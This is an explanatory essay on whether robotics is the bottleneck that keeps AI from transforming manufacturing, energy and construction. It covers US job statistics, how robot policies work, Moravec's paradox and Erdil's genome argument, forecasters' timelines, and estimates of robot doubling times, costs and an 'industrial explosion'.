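# Is robotics the bottleneck that keeps AI from transforming manufacturing, energy and construction?

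## What it means to say robotics holds AI back

An AI system can lay out a solar farm on a map, size the cables, choose the inverters and write the work schedule, but it cannot drive the steel posts into the ground, bolt on the panels or pull cable through the trenches. Crews do that, mostly with human-operated tools and vehicles. People who call robotics the bottleneck for AI generalise from cases like this one. They argue that AI can already do much of the planning, and that a shortage of machines that can do the building delays its effect on manufacturing, energy and construction. Researchers disagree about whether this is true, and about how long the delay would last if it is.

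The claim that robotics holds AI back is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. That revolution multiplied the output of cloth, iron and coal, so a change of the same size would probably have to reach physical production as well as offices.

Cognitive work here means work that a person can do entirely through a computer, such as drafting, calculating, ordering parts or writing software. Physical work needs a person or a machine on site. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, illustrates the difference with a chess robot, for which working out a move that beats a grandmaster is easier than physically moving the piece.

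### Cognitive and physical work in the three industries

*The Employment Situation* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) gives preliminary job counts for October 2026. The examples of work beside the counts apply the definitions above.

| Industry | US jobs, October 2026 | Cognitive work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 12.68 million | product design, production planning, purchasing, sales | assembly, welding, packing, machine repair |
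| Construction | 8.37 million | drawings, cost estimates, schedules, permit applications | framing, wiring, plumbing, roofing, paving |
| Utilities | 0.61 million | demand forecasts, scheduling of power plants, billing | line repair, turbine and boiler maintenance |
| Mining, quarrying, oil and gas extraction | 0.57 million | geological models, well plans | drilling, blasting, hauling |

Together these industries employ about 22 million people, or 14% of the 159.3 million on US nonfarm payrolls. Manufacturing alone produces over a tenth of US output, according to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026). The two energy rows do not match the energy industry exactly. The bureau sorts each workplace by its main activity, so a crew that builds a power plant counts under construction and a plant that makes transformers counts under manufacturing. The mining row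 includes stone quarries and metal mines as well as oil, gas and coal.

These statistics do not divide working hours into cognitive and physical, but occupations give a rough idea. In October 2026, 8.2 million Americans worked in production occupations, 7.8 million in construction and extraction, and 4.5 million in installation, maintenance and repair. Together they made up one in eight employed people. Some of them work outside the three industries, and most also do some cognitive work, such as reading fault logs. Factories also employ many people whose work is largely cognitive. The large manufacturing occupations in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A look at manufacturing occupations for National Manufacturing Day* (2025) include sales representatives, with an average wage of $85,430, as well as people who move freight and stock by hand, with an average wage of $42,620.

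AI has added to the demand for physical work. Data-centre construction in the United States ran at an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double the pace a year earlier, according to the Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). By then, construction firms had added 95,000 jobs that year and factories had added 101,000, after both cut jobs in 2025. The newspaper attributes part of the gain to the data-centre boom.

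### How a robot works

Stanford University defines a robot as an engineered object that can sense itself or its surroundings and act physically on the world. Sensors, such as cameras and force gauges, take readings. A robot policy, which may be a hand-written program or a neural network, turns those readings into movements. Actuators, such as motors and grippers, carry out the movements. A robot also needs a body and a power supply, and one without a cable has to carry its power or collect it as it goes.

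Suppose a robot arm has to push a plug into a socket. The camera image shows the plug two millimetres too far left. The policy outputs a small movement to the right, the motors make it, and the next image shows whether the plug now lines up. This loop repeats many times a second. The rate of new commands (the control frequency) and the delay between a sensor reading and the robot's response (the latency) both limit what the robot can do.

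Many factory robots do without most of this. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, describes an arm made by FANUC that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. The arm is scripted, meaning that an engineer has stored its path in advance, and the production line brings each frame to the same spot. If a frame arrived a hand's width out of place, an arm that could not sense the change would miss the joint. An autonomous robot could find the frame and adjust, because it perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without human control. A teleoperated robot falls between the two, with a person steering it from a distance. According to the survey, the large majority of industrial robots now in service are scripted or teleoperated, so the number of installed robots is a poor measure of how many could cope with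 a building site.

Autonomy also comes in degrees. Stretch, a robot from Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy boxes from containers on its own, but an employee first has to bring it to the right place.

Developers now mostly train policies for autonomous manipulation (grasping, moving, inserting and assembling things) instead of writing them by hand. A robotics expert interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes the usual method: a person teleoperates the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. Many of the newest policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts from a model already trained on images and text, and it outputs motor actions.

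A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose language and multimodal models of its time, is different from a robot policy, even when both derive from the same earlier model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that general-purpose models manipulate objects far better when they work through a vision-language-action (VLA) model than when they control the robot arm directly. Being good at planning a solar farm therefore does not make a model good at wiring one.

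### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is the input that would raise output most if there were more of it. Whether robotics is the bottleneck can therefore change as the other inputs change.

Take an invented firm that builds solar farms. In a year it can finish designs for 40 farms, get permits for 12, secure grid connections for 9 and staff crews for 6. Each farm needs one of everything, so output is the smallest of the four numbers:

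output = min(40, 12, 9, 6) = 6 farms

If AI doubled the number of designs to 80, output would stay at 6 farms. Doubling the number of crews would raise output only to 9, a 50% increase, because grid connections would then be the bottleneck.

Real production is less rigid than in the invented firm. Better scheduling, for example, might let each crew finish in fewer days, so that cognitive work replaces some physical work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero in the invented firm, and the higher it is in practice, the more AI can add to output without robots.

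The example also shows that calling robotics the bottleneck means claiming both that physical work is the scarce input and that robots are the way to get more of it. The firm could instead hire people, as American builders and factories did to meet the demand of 2026. Robots matter most where hiring cannot keep up. That may be the case in construction, where Rivière and Denain estimate that the US is short hundreds of thousands of skilled workers.

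Robotics less obviously holds AI back in manufacturing. Rivière and Denain report the view that factories have already divided their work between specialised machines and people who do the cognitive tasks, leaving few jobs that need a more dexterous robot. If so, better robot hands would be welcome but would not transform much. They also give the reply that cheaper, more general robots could automate small plants that cannot justify a custom assembly line. This reply has some force, because the present division of labour reflects what machines could do when engineers laid out the factories. Still, robotics could easily hold back construction much more than it holds back a car plant.

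### Three meanings of the claim

People who call robotics the bottleneck may mean that robots lack the skill, that there are too few of them, or that firms are slow to use them.

Robots most often lack transfer, the ability to handle objects, places or tasks they were not trained on. Rivière and Denain name this as the main obstacle to wider use, ahead of speed. In most demonstrations they reviewed, developers had tuned the robot for one task in one setting. Such a robot can work in a warehouse, where the owner can arrange the building around it, but a construction site changes every day. If skill is what robots lack, spending more on existing ones will not get the solar farm wired.

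Even if robots became skilled enough, there would still be too few of them. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the institute Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) point out that a developer who has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, whereas millions of humanoid robots would take years to build even with a perfect design. The number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently, but that was under ordinary demand, mostly for scripted machines, so it is a poor guide to how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became far more useful. A shortage of parts could slow that growth. Stanford University notes that most key components come from China, which also dominates the mining and processing of the rare earths used in robot motors.

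Slow adoption means that firms do not buy robots that already exist and work. South Korea has 1,012 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees and the United States has 285, according to International Federation of Robotics figures reproduced by Stanford University. American firms can buy much the same robot arms as Korean firms, so limits on what the robots can do cannot explain much of that gap. The mix of industries probably explains some of it, since carmakers and electronics firms buy most industrial robots. Small and midsize American firms are especially slow to adopt robots.

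Price is also an obstacle. Humanoid robots sold for average prices as high as $200,000 in 2024, nearly five years' wages for a factory worker who moves stock by hand. A robot that worked two shifts would pay for itself sooner, but only if it did the job as well as the worker, and this comparison leaves out installation and repairs. Robots for bricklaying and framing are already on the market, but a builder who buys one must also make sure it moves safely around an unpredictable site and train the crew to work beside it.

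How long the delay would last depends on which meaning applies. A better control policy can reach every compatible robot as a software update, perhaps within days. Building more robots requires more factories and motors. Adoption depends on thousands of separate firms, safety rules and how soon old equipment wears out. Someone who predicts that robotics will take ten years may mean the time needed for any one of these steps, or for all three in sequence.

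### Three views of the delay

One view is that robots will lag behind cognitive AI by decades, because seeing and moving as well as a person does is far harder to build into a machine than formal reasoning. Another is that the lag will be a few years, because AI that can do cognitive work will speed up the design and manufacture of robots, and robots will then build more robots. A third is that something other than robots limits the pace, such as permits, grid connections or capital, and that people can do much of the physical work while AI plans it and guides them in real time.

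The published arguments do not always go as far as the views they support. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, expects car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to keep their jobs until after AI has automated software engineering and the abstract parts of research. He gives no dates for this order of events, so someone who expects a short lag could accept it. Davidson and Hadshar accept much the same order. They expect physical automation to start later than cognitive automation and to go more slowly at first, but they tentatively estimate that the world's stock of robots and the machines that make them will initially double in around a year. They also expect AI-directed human labour to raise physical output, perhaps tenfold, before robots take over, so their note supports the third view as well as the second.

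Much of the disagreement is about why physical skill has been so hard to automate. If evolution spent hundreds of millions of years refining it, as Erdil supposes, AI may need far better algorithms or far more training compute to match it. If the main problem is a lack of recorded robot data, developers could collect more with enough money and time. AI as Normal Technology disputes that Moravec's paradox, the claim that skills easy for people are hard for machines, holds at all.

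Other questions are economic. How fast could manufacturers produce robots if demand jumped? How much more could human crews build with AI directing them? How far can cheap cognitive work substitute for physical work before output stops rising? If capable robots were available in large numbers, would waiting for permits still delay construction?

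## The case that robots will lag by decades

People who expect robots to trail cognitive AI by decades usually start with how long seeing and moving took to evolve. They also argue that AI progress will slow as computing power becomes harder to add, and that industries take many years to adopt a machine after it first works. Someone who accepts these claims can expect AI to design power plants long before robots weld the pipes in them.

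### Moravec's paradox

The usual statement of this idea comes from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. AI as Normal Technology quotes his claim that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at checkers or intelligence tests, but it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Moravec thought the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold the results of a billion years of experience of the world. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and in his view it feels hard only because people have not yet mastered it.

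An electrician who feeds cable through a crowded wall cavity uses the older kind of skill. When she feels the cable catch, she eases it back and tries another angle, almost without noticing. A page of circuit calculations may tire her, though a computer finishes it immediately.

Erdil thinks this explanation gets something important right, but that an ability's age cannot explain everything. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore based his version of the argument on an estimate of what evolution could have passed on.

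### Why the genome matters

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Erdil treats the strength of each synapse like a weight, one of the adjustable numbers that training sets in an artificial neural network. At one byte per weight, a brain holds about 100 terabytes. The human genome has around 3 billion base pairs, which he puts at 400 megabytes. (Two bits per pair would make it 750, but nothing turns on the difference.) The brain therefore holds roughly 250,000 times as much information as the genome:

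100 terabytes ÷ 400 megabytes = 250,000

So the genome cannot contain the brain's weights, even heavily compressed. It has room for the brain's general layout, its learning rules, and some basic instincts. Each person has to learn the rest within a lifetime. On this account, evolution improved the design of the brain's network and the method of training it, but did not train any individual's network.

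Erdil attributes any difference in performance between the brain and AI to computing power, data or algorithms. He estimates that frontier models already match or exceed the brain in computing power, and they learn from far more data. He therefore infers that where people still do better at a task, the brain has better algorithms for it.

Natural selection finds such algorithms slowly. Even in a laboratory, bacteria that resist an antibiotic can take hundreds of generations to become the majority. Erdil concludes that the brain's best algorithms should serve skills that are very old and that strongly affected survival and reproduction. Communication is old, but for most of its history a good communicator gained little because others communicated badly. The reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees is valuable but too recent. Seeing and moving are old and valuable, so he expects AI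 to have the most trouble with them.

More data can make up for worse algorithms. AI learned to write fluent English partly because developers could train it on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil pointed out that people had built up this stock of text over some 30 years, and that AI may need similarly wide use in the world to learn new skills. That would be a problem for robots, because firms will not buy many until they are useful, and they may not become useful until many are at work collecting data.

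The argument works only if evolution still had better designs to find, and Erdil acknowledges that this premise is shaky. If evolution had reached the best possible way of controlling a hand early on, the next hundred million years of selection would have added nothing. Erdil takes AI's poor performance at some tasks as a reason, though not a decisive one, to think that much better designs exist. This is nearly circular, because that poor performance is what the argument is meant to explain.

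### Which jobs would come last

Erdil also offers a test that doesn't require knowing how a skill evolved. Strong selection for a trait leaves people much alike in it. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil therefore expects AI to master a skill late if the median person and the best person perform about equally well after the same amount of training, and early if the gap is wide. This reverses the usual view that chess is hard and walking is easy, because people tend to judge a task by how far the best performers outdo everyone else. Erdil treats the gap as one signal among many.

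The test is not very reliable. Nearly everyone can tell which of two pictures is brighter, so by this test the task should be hard to automate, yet a few lines of code can do it. Surgeons probably differ a good deal in skill even after the same training, so surgery should be automated early, but Erdil expects it to be automated late. He could reply that surgeons differ mostly in judgement and have similar control of their hands. The test would then apply to parts of jobs, which someone would have to separate before using it.

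Erdil puts jobs in the late group if they require dexterity, which he distinguishes from physical presence. Teachers and pharmacists mostly work in person, but he does not think their jobs need complex perception or movement. By the same reasoning, a site manager who spends the day checking deliveries and rearranging schedules may be easier to automate than a pipefitter on the same site.

Besides software engineering and abstract research, the early group in his forecast includes writing novels, composing music, and the parts of senior management that can be done remotely. AI has since progressed quickly in software and mathematics. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews predictions from that January. By early March, the prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete already seemed too cautious. The forecaster later decided that AI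 had also disproved a prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though this was less clear on a second look.

This fits Erdil's order, but it is weak evidence for his evolutionary explanation. Developers have enormous amounts of code to train on, and a computer can test a program or check a formal proof. Someone could have predicted early progress in both fields for those reasons, without considering evolution.

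### How much progress remains

Predicting a wait of decades requires an estimate of how fast AI will work through the tasks, as well as their order. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave such an estimate in the interview with Patel. They previously ran Epoch AI together and then co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Their estimate is based on training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model.

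By Besiroglu's count, the largest models of 2025 used nine or ten orders of magnitude more training compute (a billion to ten billion times as much) than AlexNet, an early deep-learning network for recognising images. Over about the same period, AI acquired what he regarded as a few major capabilities: playing complex games, then using language well, then reasoning abstractly, writing code and doing mathematics. That is about one capability for every three orders of magnitude of compute, or one every three years.

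He thought AI might still lack several capabilities that cognitive work requires, such as staying coherent over long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as fully as a person does. But he thought computing power could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power supplies and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. At the past rate, that growth would add about one more capability. The others would come only with better algorithms or a much larger economy.

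The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a capability. Patel objected that developers had turned language models into chatbots, and then into reasoning models, with perhaps 1% more compute. Besiroglu answered that these steps look easy only because of earlier work, and that a reasoning model would have seemed out of reach in 2015. Physical skill may likewise be a small addition to existing models, or it may need a decade of groundwork that will look simple afterwards. The argument has also held up unevenly, since AI's progress on long software tasks in early 2026 was faster than at least one forecast, in *Hurtling through 2026*.

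Erdil gave 2045 as his date for AI that can do everything a remote worker does, and Besiroglu's date was about five years earlier. Neither gave a date for robots, but Erdil said he could not ask Claude to pick up a cup and move it. He also argued that animals already have many of the abilities that make a good worker, including sophisticated movement and perhaps the pursuit of long-term goals, and that an AI with those abilities might already amount to general intelligence. He described a possible world in which AI automates remote work first and software engineers take physical jobs at much higher wages than those jobs pay now.

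The forecast for full automation in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) does not take robotics into account. Erdil estimates that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year for work they could do remotely, then calculates when the chipmaker Nvidia's annual sales would reach that level. At their long-run growth rate, this would take seven or eight years. He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so his median is about 20 years, with a 30% chance of full automation within ten. As a cross-check, he estimates when all data centres together could out-compute all human brains, which also comes to around 20 years.

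His use of Moravec's paradox in the same essay is more relevant to robots. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks that need many steps. AI's advantage is smaller on tasks that suit the brain better. If that pattern extends to physical work, the first robot that can do a plumber's job may be no faster or cheaper than the plumber, and contractors would have little reason to adopt it quickly.

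The closest thing to an estimate of the lag comes from a March 2025 podcast, *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, discussed when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years, roughly 15 years later than his estimate for AI doing remote work. Some of that gap may be the time physical industries need to catch up, but he did not say so. Barnett expected such growth within 10 to 15 years.

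Erdil has changed his dates before. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier comparison of three forecasters, his median was 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, compared with 13 years for Ajeya Cotra and 4 for Daniel Kokotajlo. By April 2025 he had halved that figure, for a slightly stricter milestone. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) reports that forecasters generally moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, but Besiroglu did not. It also reports that every forecaster in its comparison who revised a date between January and April 2026 chose an earlier one. The 2045 estimate predates those 2026 revisions and is best read as a view from early 2025.

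### From the first demonstration to wide use

Self-driving cars are the usual example of how long a working robot can take to spread. Waymo, the best-known developer, began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. The newsletter describes self-driving cars as already much safer than human drivers, but people are only now noticing them on the roads, and some want to ban them.

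Those 15 years include delays in both skill and adoption. For much of the time, engineers were still teaching the cars to handle rare situations. The need for permits and public trust, and the cost of entering each new city, also delayed adoption. The precedent does not show how much each kind of delay contributed, so a builder cannot use it to predict how soon a robot will be adopted once it works reliably.

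In some ways construction robots face a harder problem than self-driving cars. A car has to steer, accelerate and brake without hitting anything, while a robot that installs pipes has to handle parts that vary in shape, weight and stiffness. Self-driving developers could also put their sensors on cars that were already mass-produced, but nobody yet makes general-purpose robots on that scale.

Factory robots are easier to deploy than self-driving cars. A car that makes a mistake on a public road can kill a stranger, so its developer has to show that its cars are very safe before putting many on the road. A factory owner can put a fence around a robot and accept the occasional dropped part. Self-driving cars are therefore a better guide to robots on building sites, where people and machines share a changing space, than to robots on assembly lines.

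The newsletter also cites a precedent from manufacturing, where electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories because the surrounding infrastructure was not there. This supports a long delay without relying on an argument about evolution. Even if robots became as dexterous as people next year, factories would need time to rearrange their work around them. How much time is uncertain, since a robot that can stand in for a worker may fit into an existing factory more easily than electric motors did.

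### Has anyone tested the paradox?

The newsletter's main objection to Moravec's paradox is that nobody has tested it. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and check whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | playing soccer |
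| **Hard for people** | searching the web | predicting hit songs or stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and AI, because programmers solve them routinely, and they avoid tasks that seem hopeless for both. That leaves tasks that people can do and AI cannot, such as soccer, and tasks where AI greatly extends what people can do, such as web search. Looking only at these two kinds of task will show a strong inverse relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI, even if there is none across all tasks.

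This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law, but it does less to weaken the forecast about plumbers. When AI will change construction depends on the work done there, not on stock prices or tic-tac-toe, and construction workers clearly do many things that robots cannot. Erdil also does not claim that tasks that are hard for people are always easy for machines, or the reverse. He thinks that brains and artificial networks work on similar principles, so one would expect them to find similar tasks difficult, but that the slow and peculiar course of natural selection hides this connection.

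The newsletter also makes a more basic objection to the evolutionary story. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s system that could work out how to stack blocks. Such programs reasoned well where the rules were complete, as in chess, but failed in open-ended situations that needed common sense. The newsletter suggests that abstract reasoning may depend on evolutionarily older abilities, so that a machine can't learn it without them. If so, much cognitive work may be harder to automate than Moravec implied, and the gap between cognitive and physical automation could be narrower than his followers expect.

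Computer vision is the hardest case for the evolutionary account to explain. Researchers used to cite it as a prime example of the paradox, but around 2012 and 2013 deep learning sharply improved the recognition of objects in images. Sight is about as old as movement and at least as important for survival, so by Erdil's two conditions computer vision should have come late. Instead, it came before fluent language and before the advances in abstract reasoning that Besiroglu counted. Erdil could answer that labelled photographs were plentiful and that recognising objects is only a small part of seeing. But then the supply of data, which developers can increase, explains the order in which these abilities arrived at least as well as evolution does.

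The newsletter concludes that a breakthrough in robotics could also come without warning. Most of the ideas behind deep learning existed when Moravec published *Mind Children*, but researchers did not yet have graphics processors to run them on. But the breakthrough in vision came nearly 25 years after the book, and for most of that time a forecaster would have been right to say that it was not coming soon.

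### From an order to a number of years

The ordering survives in a weaker form. Jobs that need dexterity in changing places will probably come after most cognitive work, mainly because robots lack data and people are very good at such jobs. That does not make the gap long. Suppose that physical skill needs some extra training compute beyond what cognitive work needs, and leave aside better algorithms, which would shorten the wait:

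lag in years = extra orders of magnitude needed ÷ orders of magnitude added per year

If physical skill is one more capability of the kind Besiroglu counted, it needs about three more orders of magnitude of training compute. Robots would then lag by three years if compute grows tenfold a year, roughly the pace he described, or by 30 years if growth falls to 26% a year, a tenth of an order of magnitude. The order of tasks is the same in both cases, and the time firms take to adopt the robots would add to the lag.

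Erdil's expectation that compute growth will slow therefore matters more to the length of the lag than his argument about the genome. Roboticists can accept that remote work will be automated before physical work and still expect a short wait. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gave 2030 as his median for robots that run households entirely on their own. He has a commercial interest in being right, and running a household differs from construction work. But his date is 15 years earlier than Erdil's date for remote work alone.

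## The case that robots will lag by only a few years

The argument for a short lag is that robots capable of factory work can help make more robots, which can then help make still more. A human workforce, by contrast, grows only as fast as people raise children or move in. If each round of production is quick enough, robots could start years behind and still catch up soon.

Davidson and Hadshar call this process an industrial explosion. If no step needed a person, a group of factories could carry it out together, without any single robot having to build a copy of itself. Some machines would cut gears, others would make the tools that cut the gears, and others would put up the next building.

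### Why physical work would start later

Like Erdil, Davidson and Hadshar expect cognitive work to be automated before physical work, but their argument doesn't rely on evolution, so it would hold even if Erdil were wrong about the genome. They argue that AI research and other valuable cognitive work covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work does. Firms already have documents and meeting notes that record how people do cognitive work, whereas data about physical tasks is expensive to collect. Tasks done on a computer also avoid physical problems such as jammed parts.

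They expect the slow start partly because technical progress is slower for robots than for AI. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. They guess that the same improvement in robots takes one to four years. Each round of the loop also takes longer, because building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts chip manufacturing last, after AI software and chip design, for similar reasons.

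Once robots start to replace people working under AI direction, how soon they catch up depends on the robot doubling time, which is how long the stock of robots and the machines that make them takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it for a world with today's machines and plentiful AI that can control a robot as well as people control their bodies.

### Two estimates of the doubling time

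One estimate compares what factories produce in a year with what the factories themselves are worth. If a billion-dollar factory made a billion dollars' worth of new factory equipment every year, the stock of equipment could double in a year. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives:

doubling time = $5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year = 2.1 years

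Davidson and Hadshar's note gives both sums in billions, but this must be a mistake, because an output of $2.6 billion would be about $200 a year for each American factory worker. The mistake does not affect the ratio between the two sums.

They then adjust the two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, which is roughly half of the total. They think running factories day and night would more than offset that cost. AI management might also raise output two- to fourfold, so they arrive at about a year or less.

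This estimate is very rough. It counts everything that manufacturers make as new capital, but a biscuit factory cannot make machine tools. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on, and it ignores machines wearing out. On the other hand, it assumes that new machines stand idle until the whole stock has doubled. If each one went to work immediately, growth would compound and the doubling time would fall from two years to about 1.4.

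The other estimate asks how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot works three times as many hours and, under expert AI control, gets twice as much done per hour:

$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year = 0.42 years, or 5 months

Five months is too short a doubling time, mainly because of the cost of the factories. Today a plant's owner spreads its cost over perhaps ten years, so the price of each robot includes only a small part of it. If the number of robots had to double every year, the number of plants would have to double too, and their owners would have to recover the cost ten times as fast. If doubling took two years, the factory cost per robot would be five times today's. A robot would earn $480,000 in that time, almost five times its price, which would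 roughly cover the higher cost even if today's whole price were factory cost.

Building quickly is also expensive. A new factory usually takes one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would leave only weeks for construction. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because AI could do the cognitive work that may now make up half the cost of a robot. They give this method less weight than the comparison with factory output.

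They are right to do so, because the $240,000 depends on current wages for physical work, and a large supply of robots would push those wages down. The money could therefore run short long before the factories reached any physical limit.

### One year or several

Davidson and Hadshar give two different estimates of the initial doubling time. In the main text of their note they write "on the order of a year", but in the appendix where they derive the figure they conclude "on the order of a few years". In the version for the forum LessWrong, they again write that machines could replicate themselves "about once per year". The longer estimate fits the historical examples they cite, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years while demand was high.

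The difference matters because replacing much of the world's physical labour would take many doublings. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, which would take ten years if each took one year and thirty if each took three, so a doubling time of a few years can mean a lag of decades.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double faster as manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply. When robots take half as much effort to make, their number can grow twice as fast. Across the economy, a product's cost halves after its output has doubled about three times, though for computer chips a fifth of a doubling has been enough. They have no reliable figure for robots and guess that it will take one to five doublings.

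Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on, so ten doublings take a little over five years. If the first doubling takes three years instead, the same ten take 16 years. Learning shortens both forecasts, but the one with the slower start still takes about three times as long. The acceleration would also have to end at some point. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a limit of days or weeks per doubling, based on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply.

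### How cheap robots could become

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates how far costs would fall as production grows. He starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000 and yearly output of perhaps 10,000. Solar panels became about 20% cheaper each time production doubled, and he assumes the same for robots:

cost after n doublings = $100,000 × 0.8ⁿ

After ten doublings, with output at about 10 million a year, a robot would cost about $10,700, roughly what a car costs to make. A humanoid contains only a tenth as much material as a car, so Todd thinks $2,000 may eventually be possible. His result depends heavily on the 20% rate. He cites rates in other industries from 5% to 40%, at which ten doublings would bring the cost to $60,000 and $600 respectively.

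A $10,000 robot that ran day and night for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Todd adds about as much again for maintenance and 3 cents for electricity. He estimates that the AI controlling the robot would initially cost up to $10 an hour, but expects better algorithms to make this cost negligible within six years. The total would then be under a dollar an hour, far below a worker's wage in a rich country. But a machine with dozens of moving joints may not last through three years of nonstop work, and if it wore out in one year, the hardware would cost three times as much per hour.

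Prices in 2026 are already well below $100,000. AgiBot, a large Chinese maker, took in almost $300 million in the first half of the year and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most $31,000 per robot, and probably less, since some of the revenue probably came from other products. On Todd's curve, a robot would still cost about $60,000 when output reaches 50,000 a year.

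But many of the cheap robots are not meant for factory or construction work. The Chinese company PrimeBOT sells personal robots from about $3,000, and Noetix's Bumi, also Chinese, costs less than $1,600. The market research firm Counterpoint, quoted in Daily Maverick, describes such products as built for interaction and mobility instead of work tasks. Part of the fall in price comes from making less capable robots, whereas Todd's curve is about making the same robot more cheaply.

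Much more boldly, Todd claims that the world's car factories could switch to making about a billion robots a year, and that this might take less than five years. The factories turn out about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kilograms in total. If they made 80-kilogram robots instead and kept half of that capacity, they could produce about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. Without the car factories, he notes, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year. He guesses that a superintelligent system would speed up the expansion two to ten times.

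### Counting every industry

Davidson and Hadshar's comparison leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes them by using the US government's input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. Steel mills need ore, machine builders need steel, and mines need machines. These purchases, along with the equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out, let one calculate how quickly the whole system could grow if it put all its output into expansion.

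An invented industrial region shows how this works. Suppose that it makes $100 of goods a year with $80 of machines and buildings. It uses up $50 of the goods as materials and energy and another $6 to replace worn-out equipment, which leaves $44 for growth:

growth rate = $44 ÷ $80 = 0.55 a year

doubling time = 0.69 ÷ 0.55 = 1.3 years

(The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which appears because new equipment starts producing as soon as it is in place.) The real calculation does the same for about 400 industries together and finds the mix that can grow fastest. Economists call the growth rate of that mix the von Neumann growth rate.

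*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical series on LessWrong, gives the growth rates in detail. The table converts them into doubling times, and each row includes one more cost than the row above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
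| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Time to build and install equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Goods and services for people to consume | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The last row uses a standard economic model of how much people choose to save. Consuming some of the new output, instead of putting it all into more machines, is enough on its own to roughly double the doubling time. Estimates of a year and of a few years can therefore both be right, depending on how much is reinvested. Countries competing for industrial or military power might save more than the model assumes.

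Robots play a small part in these results. The series assumes a $30,000 humanoid that replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output, while machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from about 5% to nearly 20%. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate significantly. That overstates the point, because in the series such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at present working hours.

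These figures apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy is far from that mix, so Binder also modelled the transition. He estimates that if AI that could do all human work arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. For energy and construction, the initial four-year doubling matters more than the one-year doubling time.

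The agreement between Binder's result and Davidson and Hadshar's is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison of factory output with factory value, and the LessWrong series also built on earlier work by Arnscheidt. Both calculations also assume a fully automated economy from the start. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that self-replicating machines would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research, but their result also depends on full automation.

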